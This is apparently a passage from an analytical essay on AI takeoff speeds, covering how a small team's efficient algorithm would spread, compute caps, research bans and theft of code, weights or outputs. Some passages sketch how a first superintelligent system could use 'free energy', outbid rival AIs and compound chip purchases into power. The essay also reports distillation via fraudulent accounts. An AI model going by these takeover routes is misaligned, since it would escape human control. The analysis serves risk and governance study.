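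Christiano is less confident in gradual progress than his role in the debate suggests. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. That is much higher than Greenblatt's 3% for a small team reaching ASI within two weeks, but it also covers takeoffs at large companies. Greenblatt also gives a 10% chance of a large jump before full automation. Even if that 10% includes the whole 3%, at least two-thirds of it would come from other kinds of jump.

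## Who gains once the algorithm spreads

Suppose a small team has found the algorithm, trained a system on its 32 chips and jumped past the large companies. The sixth premise is that the team stays ahead long enough for its lead to matter. That depends on how soon a company with far more chips gets the same algorithm, and on what the company can then do with it.

### The access effect and the performance effect

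Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of how better methods spread. They write the performance *p* of an AI system as

*p* = *f*(*i*),

where *i* is the money a developer spends on training compute. The function *f* combines how much compute a dollar buys with how well the algorithm turns compute into performance. Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, so *f*(*i*) rises over time for every *i*.

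One result is that a given level of performance costs less each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that labelled 93% of ImageNet's photographs correctly, and by 2021 it cost $5. The other is that a developer who keeps spending the same amount gets a better system, which they call the performance effect. In 2021, a developer with $1,000 to spend could train a program that labelled more than 93% of the photographs correctly.

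Pilz and colleagues illustrate how the effects combine by imagining a very large spender, a company with a moderate budget and a lone individual. A new ability appears once a system's performance crosses a threshold. As *f* rises, the large spender crosses the threshold first, then the company, and finally the individual. By then the large spender has a much better system, and it keeps getting new abilities first even as earlier ones spread to everyone.

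This argument rests on assumptions, mainly that more compute improves performance and that everyone gets each improvement at the same time. Past results fit it fairly well. GPT-4, the first training run above 10^25 FLOP, could do things in mathematics and programming that earlier models couldn't. But the developer that uses the most compute doesn't always get the best model. Grok 4 did no better than models that had used far less. Small training runs can also produce narrow abilities. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, needed only about 10^20 FLOP, which the small team's chips could perform in about two hours.

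### What a company with more chips gets from the idea

The small team can perform about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a month. If its algorithm has a compute-equivalent gain of 100, its system is as good as one the old method would produce with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If a laboratory then copies the algorithm and puts 5 × 10^26 FLOP into a run, it gets the equivalent of 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

The laboratory still has over 15,000 times the team's compute, as it did before the discovery. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of ability, the gap in ability is also unchanged. An improvement that helps larger runs more would widen the gap. If the gain doubled with each tenfold increase in the size of the run, the laboratory's gain would be close to 1,900 instead of 100.

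With a gain of 100, the team never leads, because its month of computing is equivalent to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, far below what the laboratory could already do. With a gain of a million, the month is equivalent to 3 × 10^28 FLOP, or 60 times the laboratory's best run by the old method. The team is then well ahead until the laboratory trains a system with the same algorithm.

That training could be very quick. The team's run took 32 chips for 30 days, or about 23,000 chip-hours, which a laboratory with 100,000 H100s could supply in 14 minutes. Few training runs can be spread efficiently across that many chips. But if this one could use 30 times as many chips as the team had, the laboratory could finish it in a day with about 1% of its hardware.

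The remaining lead is the time rivals need to learn the algorithm and get it working, which is easier if the algorithm is short. Greenblatt, in his reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, says that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, although researchers took many years to get this far. A copier can start from the guide instead of repeating those years of research. It still has to acquire some know-how, but it has room for many more failed attempts than the inventor had.

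### How a small team could stay ahead

The team's simplest option is to keep the algorithm secret. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues say new methods now spread mainly through leaks, people who change employers, and other researchers who have the same idea.

A few dozen people can probably keep a secret better than a few thousand. But anyone who leaves the team can memorize a short algorithm and take it with them. The team would also have to hide its results, because a rival who knows that something is possible will look much harder for it. Hiding results makes it difficult to raise money or sell a product, which are the usual ways to get more chips.

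Copying would also matter less if extra compute added little. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company that spent 15,000 times as much on a digit reader would gain almost nothing. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling, and they expect small developers to catch up wherever such a ceiling exists.

General intelligence may have a ceiling too, but the laboratory would still have an advantage over the team if both reached it. With 100,000 chips, the laboratory could run about 83,000 minds at human speed, while the team could run only 27.

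Byrnes instead relies mainly on the possibility that the first system acts before anybody copies it. In *Foom & Doom 1* he uses the term "free energy" for opportunities to gain power that nobody has taken yet. Examples are profitable businesses nobody has started and chips nobody has secured against hackers or bid up in price. The amount of free energy depends on who is looking, since a superintelligence would see opportunities that people miss.

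Christiano has suggested that well-behaved AIs could use up these opportunities before a dangerous one arrives. Byrnes doubts this. He argues that even if mediocre AGIs had already been spreading around the world for five years, a vastly better system could still outbid or crush them all, and that each chip it gained would make it better at gaining the next.

A rough calculation makes this more plausible. If the team's 27 minds work around the clock for $100 an hour each, they earn about $1.9 million in the first month. Spending all of that on chips at $2 an hour each rents 1,350 chips for the second month. The minds on those chips earn about $82 million, which rents 57,000 chips for the third.

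The calculation assumes there will always be enough customers and spare chips, which is doubtful when chips are scarce. A thousand brilliant workers from an unknown company would also attract attention and make rivals try harder to copy them. If a rival with 100,000 chips managed this after one month, it would start with 83,000 minds while the team had about 1,100. If copying took four months, the team might already have as much hardware as the rival.

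### How long copying has taken

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 without publishing its training method. A little over four months later, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, which matched levels that o1-preview had been the first to reach on several benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the institute's work on models whose weights anyone can download, describes R1 as rivalling o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost.

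OpenAI's lead was longer than this, since it had the method before it released anything. DeepSeek was also unusually well prepared. It had finished DeepSeek-V3 only weeks before R1, so it already had a strong model to train further, a large cluster and experienced staff. It may have been working on similar ideas before o1-preview came out, in which case R1 was partly an independent discovery.

R1 was also a worse substitute for the best closed models than you would expect from its scores. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think more highly of two open models from 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, and say these can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

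Later estimates give a similar delay. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. At the frontier's recent pace of about 15 points a year, gaining 8 points would take more than six months, so four months may be a little low. However, the two measures needn't agree exactly, because the frontier advances in steps.

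The delay looks longer on tests that developers can't see in advance. A separate analysis of 17 benchmarks put open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. It also found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking skills by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months previously, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In October 2026, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

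Many companies that make open models have much less compute than the leaders. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet Zhipu (now Z.ai), which makes the GLM models, stays within about half a year of the frontier on a small fraction of the leaders' budgets, so a shortage of compute evidently doesn't prevent fast copying.

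A small team with a new algorithm would face copiers with thousands of times its compute. These copiers should be able to move faster than followers like Z.ai, which have ten times less compute than the labs they copy. But those followers were copying improvements to a kind of model they already knew how to build. An unfamiliar learning algorithm would also give its inventors a head start in know-how, and nobody can say how many months that would add to their lead.

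### How fast an existing capability gets cheaper

After the large companies have copied an algorithm, the access effect lets smaller groups get the same results. Researchers measure this as catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability. For a long time the standard estimate was a factor of about three a year, from a 2024 study by Ho and others that covered only pretraining.

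The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later got a much higher figure for models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the paper picks out every model that reached the score with less training compute than any model before. A line through those models shows how fast the compute requirement fell. The median over all the scores was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was close to 60.

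These figures include the later stages of training, which the older study left out, so some of the increase is real progress that the old figure missed. But the method's results depend heavily on the choice of score. The requirement fell by a factor of about 2 a year at one score and about 30,000 a year at another.

One critic objected that the high result came from a few inefficient models. Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 had used huge amounts of compute for their level of ability, so the next models of similar ability looked extremely efficient by comparison. When MIRI's analyst left both out, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that these two models weren't the main cause of the high result.

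The critic had other reasons to think the method overstates progress. Developers train newer models more heavily for the kinds of tasks found in benchmarks. Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer questions, which a comparison of training compute ignores. Even so, the two forecasts were fairly close. MIRI expected a factor of 20 over the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200, and the critic's forecast implied a factor of about 13.

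Figures from Epoch AI show how much the starting point matters. Grok 4 scored 147.4 on the Capabilities Index in July 2025 after about 5 × 10^26 FLOP of training. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148.2 in January 2026 after about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. It matched Grok 4 with 86 times less compute in under seven months, which is equivalent to a reduction of about 3,000 times per year.

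GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and used perhaps 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Kimi K2.5 used only 11 times less compute than GPT-5 and still scored slightly lower. Epoch AI labels its compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative.

These rates all concern training, but running a capable model also gets cheap quickly. In August 2025, Epoch AI reported that models small enough to run on a gaming graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

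### How long a compute cap would hold

Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments can deal with the most severe risks by overseeing the largest spenders, at least for a time. How long this works depends on how quickly others catch up.

Suppose a law limits training runs to 10^24 FLOP, and a dangerous system takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train with today's methods. The methods have to become 500 times more efficient before somebody can train that system legally. If the compute requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, this takes

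ln 500 / ln *r* years.

The last column of the table gives the same calculation for a month's work on 32 H100s, which requires the 15,000-fold gain from earlier.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until a month on 32 H100s is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times (Ho and others) | 5.7 | 8.8 |
| 16 times (MIRI's median) | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 60 times (MIRI's weighted average) | 1.5 | 2.3 |

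Even the bottom row may assume too slow a catch-up for a system like Grok 4, since Kimi K2.5 closed most of the gap in under seven months. A more efficient frontier model would probably take longer to reproduce.

The table also leaves out the slowdown in progress that a cap would probably cause. Developers use large models as teachers for small ones, and a government cap on new training runs would stop the supply of better teachers, although the existing ones would remain.

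### Limits on research as well as training

A cap that fails within a few years isn't much use to people who want to prevent superintelligence for decades. MIRI has therefore proposed a treaty that also limits research, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. As Forethought describes it, the treaty would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP and prohibit research on better AI algorithms. MIRI cites the threefold yearly fall in compute requirements. It concedes that a ban on research may be "controversial and normally a bad idea" but considers one necessary here.

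Anyone who expects a small team to make the discovery has a good argument for limiting research directly, because a cap on compute doesn't prevent people from having ideas. Barnett found that a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the past innovations in his catalogue.

Forethought thinks a cap would last longer than MIRI fears. If most past improvements were scale-dependent, much of the measured progress came from larger runs, which the cap would forbid. Forethought cites a projection by Gundlach and colleagues that efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 for developers whose runs kept growing, but only 155-fold for a developer who stayed at 10^18 FLOP.

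Those totals correspond to yearly factors of about 3.5 and 1.9. With a factor of 1.9, the cap would hold for almost ten years. Most of the 155-fold gain came from a single change, the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Without another invention of that size, the cap would last even longer. Forethought concludes that governments have less need to ban research if they cap training runs.

The same reasoning counts against slowing research while letting computing power grow. Forethought's example is *AI 2040*, a proposal under which the largest runs would grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while algorithmic progress slowed. Larger runs make scale-dependent ideas easier to notice, so it would be hard to keep people from finding them.

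However, Forethought's argument has a gap. The slow rate applies to the loss on ordinary text in training runs a million times smaller than the cap, and progress in useful abilities just below the cap has been much faster. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so it would have been legal under the treaty. It outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, which Alibaba had released seven and a half months earlier and trained with about ten times as much compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about 40-fold a year.

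Forethought's conclusion may still hold, because Alibaba had larger models to help it and could use methods that other companies had developed on bigger clusters. A strict cap would remove some of that help. But the comparison makes it risky to rely on a cap alone for a decade of safety.

None of these rates allows for a sudden discovery. An algorithm with a 500-fold gain at that scale would bring the dangerous system under the cap as soon as somebody found it. For anyone who takes the small-team scenario seriously, this is the strongest reason to want limits on research.

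### If tens of thousands could train the system

Byrnes estimates that training his new kind of system would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, one-fiftieth of the proposed cap, so it would be legal from the start. He expects a run to take a couple of weeks on ten H100s, which would cost less than $7,000 at $2 per chip-hour. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that tens of thousands of actors would be able to train such a system, so knowing where all the giant data centres are would help governments only marginally.

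He has little hope for limits on research either. He thinks progress toward AGI comes from researchers who play with toy models and post their results online, and that governments are very unlikely to regulate that. He recalls that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm. By his account, the restrictions failed to stop it from spreading and were struck down as unconstitutional.

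MIRI and Byrnes agree that a cap on training runs isn't enough, but they disagree about whether governments could control the research. A treaty would have the best chance before anyone had found the algorithm, because there would not yet be a short codebase to post online. Byrnes thinks that after the discovery, only a group with excellent secrecy and a large lead could slow things down, by using up its lead on safety tests, and he expects this to gain months at best.

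The number of people who can train the system depends on how efficient its early versions are. If they need 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime, as Greenblatt thinks possible, a training run would cost about $420 million and the cap would forbid it. A modest start-up could afford a run if the cost fell a thousandfold, which would take 6.3 years at a catch-up rate of 3 times a year, or 2.5 years at 16 times a year.

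AISI calls this kind of delay "preparation time" because people with access to the best systems can use it to fix weaknesses before everyone has the same abilities. Even a few months can help with software. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. A company with a better model could have found and fixed such flaws earlier.

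Preparation helps less where attack is easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of toxic agents, for which even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure. If the first system costs only $7,000 to train, there may also be little time to prepare, because thousands of other groups could afford to build one as soon as they learned how.

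## What a thief would gain from the code

A group that could never discover the algorithm might still steal it. What the thief could then do depends on what was stolen. A laboratory has at least four things worth taking: the core code, the full training recipe (the data mixture, settings and procedures behind a finished model), the weights, and the model's outputs, which a rival can collect and use for distillation.

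| What the thief takes | Rough size | What the thief can do at once | What the thief still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core code | 400 kilobytes | Study the method and train toy models | Data, settings, know-how and the compute for a full run |
| Full training recipe | A few megabytes, without the data | Start a full training run with fewer false starts | Compute, the data and experienced staff |
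| Weights | 1 terabyte | Run the model or fine-tune it | The means to build its successor |
| Outputs | 130 gigabytes | Add particular skills to an existing model | A good model to train, and any ability the outputs don't show |

The first size is for code of 10,000 lines, with 40 characters a line. The third is for a trillion weights at one byte each, which take up 2.5 million times as much space as the code. The last is for 16 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens, at four characters a token. Training data can be larger than any of these. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, which fill about 59 terabytes at the same four characters a token, though a thief could download much of that kind of text from the public web.

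A thief gets a working system straight away only by stealing the weights. A small team's 32 H100s have about 2.6 terabytes of memory in total, enough to run a stolen model with a trillion weights. If the team stole the recipe for Grok 4 instead, it would need 1,250 years to train the model on those chips.

### Guarding an idea that fits in a conversation

Model weights are easier to protect than the core code because they are much larger. Suppose a laboratory lets no more than 10 gigabytes a day leave the servers that hold its model. A thief would need 100 days to copy out a terabyte of weights, which gives the laboratory time to notice. The core code would use 0.004% of one day's limit.

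A short idea can also leave in somebody's memory. The central step of the transformer is

attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*) *V*.

Each word in a passage has a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. The network compares a word's query with the keys of the words available to the network. The softmax function turns the results into shares that add up to one, and the network uses these shares to average the values. A good programmer who heard this explained could write the code in an afternoon.

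The research organisation RAND consulted 20 experts about protecting ideas of this kind. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts thought an idea like attention could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The study found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to defend.

In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published RAND's earlier guidance, which dealt with weights. Both reports define five levels of security, and the highest might stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. At the second level, a laboratory keeps its weights only on servers, never on laptops. It can't apply that rule to ideas, because researchers need to know them to do their jobs.

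RAND's main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that no single insider can take all of it. This could work for a company whose advantage consists of hundreds of separate improvements, but it would work badly for a 10,000-line algorithm, because anyone who works on its core probably has to understand most of it.

A small team has fewer people who could leak the algorithm. If each person who knows it has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, a team of 30 has a 26% chance of a leak that year, and a company where 3,000 people know it is almost certain to have one.

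Some businesses already protect secrets that can be explained quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the example of trading firms in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. People at these firms had told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage, yet the firms stay ahead. But many trading firms also make departing employees wait months before joining a competitor, and California, where most of the leading American AI laboratories are based, generally doesn't enforce such agreements.

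### What the secrets are worth, and to whom

Aschenbrenner thought laboratories should secure their algorithmic secrets (unpublished ideas and training recipes) even before their weights. He argued that GPT-4's weights would be of little use to China without the recipe. But laboratories were already developing the methods for far more capable systems, and had stopped publishing their advances.

He estimated that these secrets could be worth as much as 10 to 100 times more compute. He put algorithmic progress at about half an order of magnitude, or a factor of 3.2, a year. At that rate, a laboratory that kept its methods secret would need a tenth of the compute of a rival whose methods had stood still for two years, and a hundredth after four.

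Rivals usually keep improving their methods, so the upper figure is probably too high. Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets, but predicted that they would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. Two years later, the best open models, most of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by months. The leaks he predicted would explain this small gap, but lawful copying, distillation and independent discovery would explain it equally well.

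RAND gives a different reason to value ideas. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide one model that will soon be out of date. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a training method is valuable only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to use it.

Suppose the leading company trains on 5 × 10^26 FLOP with a secret method that is ten times as efficient as the published ones. A rival state with equally good chips has a tenth of the company's effective compute, and stealing the method closes the whole gap. A small team that can perform 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a month has about 1/150,000 of the company's effective compute before the theft and about 1/15,000 after it.

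DeepSeek published a detailed account of how it trained V3, but the small team would need ten years to repeat the run. A company with 100,000 H100s could supply the chip-hours in 28 hours. So today a thief without chips gains little from a training recipe, except perhaps by selling it to somebody who has them.

An algorithm that needed only a few chips would remove most of this barrier. Byrnes estimates that training would take two weeks on ten H100s, so someone who stole the code could soon have a trained system. A thief with 32 such chips could run three attempts at a time, or nearly 80 a year, and might work out the missing settings by trial and error. Stealing the code would then be almost as useful as stealing the weights, and much easier.

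The weights would be easier to steal too. At Byrnes's upper estimate of 100 gigabytes, a thief could copy them out in ten days under the hypothetical daily limit. But if a run takes nine months, the thief would have time for only one or two attempts, so what the inventors learned from their failures would be much more valuable.

### Thefts and leaks so far

The public record consists mostly of detected thefts, so it probably leaves out the most successful ones. The best-known prosecution is of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied more than 1,000 confidential files to his personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

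While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document on Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". There is no public sign that Zhisuan did so. In a June 2026 order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), the judge described Zhisuan as a company that Ding was "in the process of forming" when he took the files.

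A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge let the theft convictions stand but threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge sentenced Ding on 1 September to a day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months.

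Ding's arrest may be one reason he never built anything. But even without it, he would have needed a great deal of money and thousands of chips to use the plans he took, which were for linking that many chips together. He also took neither a model's core code nor its weights, so his case is only indirect evidence about what a thief could do with a short algorithm.

Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union had the resources that Ding lacked. It tested a close copy in August 1949. Estimates of the time saved are usually a year or two, because the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors. A state with plenty of chips might also save time by stealing a recipe, and it would have much less left to build.

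Lawsuits between laboratories have so far produced less evidence. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that former xAI employees had taken confidential information, including source code, to their new jobs. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 and again, permanently, in June. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) says xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to reveal secrets, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so.

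Judge Lin did not decide whether xAI's secrets had reached OpenAI or helped it. OpenAI was already at the frontier, so any benefit would be hard to see from outside. She did hold, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), that asking a new employee to talk about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft. A rival could learn a good deal about a short algorithm from such a conversation.

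The closest thing to a test of what code is worth without weights came at the end of March 2026, when Anthropic mistakenly published the full source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that the leak contained around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. Anthropic soon took the code down, but people had already copied it more than 40,000 times, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Inside Claude Code*.

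The leaked code is about 2,500 times as long as microgpt, but it is a harness, the software that lets a model use tools. It doesn't include the model, so anyone who copied it still had to connect it to Claude or another model. Nolan notes that some of Claude Code's abilities come from the harness, and that competitors could use the leak to improve their own products. No competitor is publicly known to have matched Claude Code that way. The leak therefore shows how fast copied code can spread, but not what a thief could do with a core algorithm.

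The companies most likely to have gained a comparable capability took a model's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The laboratories mostly wanted Claude's skill at programming, reasoning and using tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which provides scores for reinforcement learning.

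These are allegations by a competitor that supports limits on selling chips to China. The White House has also accused China of industrial-scale distillation, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Anthropic says the rapid progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on American models, but it hasn't published a measurement of how much.

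If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, MiniMax would have collected 26 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Developers can still improve a trained model considerably with a small amount of well-chosen text. But MiniMax had to have a capable model already, and Anthropic says that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips.

Distillation also leaves the taker dependent on the original developer. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Moonshot's models come close to the frontier, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of their performance comes from distilling Claude.

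The same technique could hurt a small team even if it kept its code secret. If the team sold access to its system, large companies could train their own models on its answers without learning the algorithm. They would copy the skills that customers could see, but probably not an ability to keep learning from experience.

### The costs of secrecy

Before the atomic bomb, Leo Szilard urged other physicists to stop publishing on nuclear fission, while Niels Bohr insisted that secrecy had no place in physics. In 1940, Enrico Fermi found that very pure graphite would work in a reactor, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish the result. German physicists had tested less pure graphite and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. The secret was short, though historians disagree about how much turning to heavy water delayed the Germans.

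Secrecy also slows the laboratories that keep it. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner concedes that security might slow them by 10%, but argues that progress at 90% speed is better than losing everything to theft. Over three years, a 10% slowdown sets a laboratory back by less than four months. By his reasoning, the security measures are worthwhile if they delay rivals by longer than that, but if the secrets leak anyway, the laboratory has lost that time for nothing.

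The strictest measures could cost far more than 10%. At RAND's highest security level, nobody can work from home on the protected ideas, and researchers face travel restrictions and may live on site. Nobody can work in more than one of the most sensitive areas, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed that strong protection is costly and sometimes necessary, but they disagreed about when the benefits justify the cost.

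Outsiders also lose the ability to check what a laboratory is doing. Without OpenAI's compute figure for GPT-4.5, for example, they can't tell how much of the model's ability came from better methods. Employees may find it harder to raise an alarm, too. RAND's second security level includes protection for whistleblowers, but from the fourth level, companies also review what their staff publish and set rules for their social media use.

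Secrecy can slow safety research as well, because a method that makes AI safer can also make it more useful. RAND's example of a valuable secret is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Christiano and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017. If they had kept it secret, their competitors would have had less useful chatbots, but would also have lacked one of the main ways to get a model to do what people want.

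A small team with a short algorithm would face a harder choice. If Byrnes is right about the cost, publishing the code for safety researchers to study would also let tens of thousands of others train the system. If the team kept the code secret, only a few dozen people would be judging whether the system was safe. The team could let outside evaluators test the system without showing them the code, but evaluators who couldn't see how it worked might miss a serious problem.
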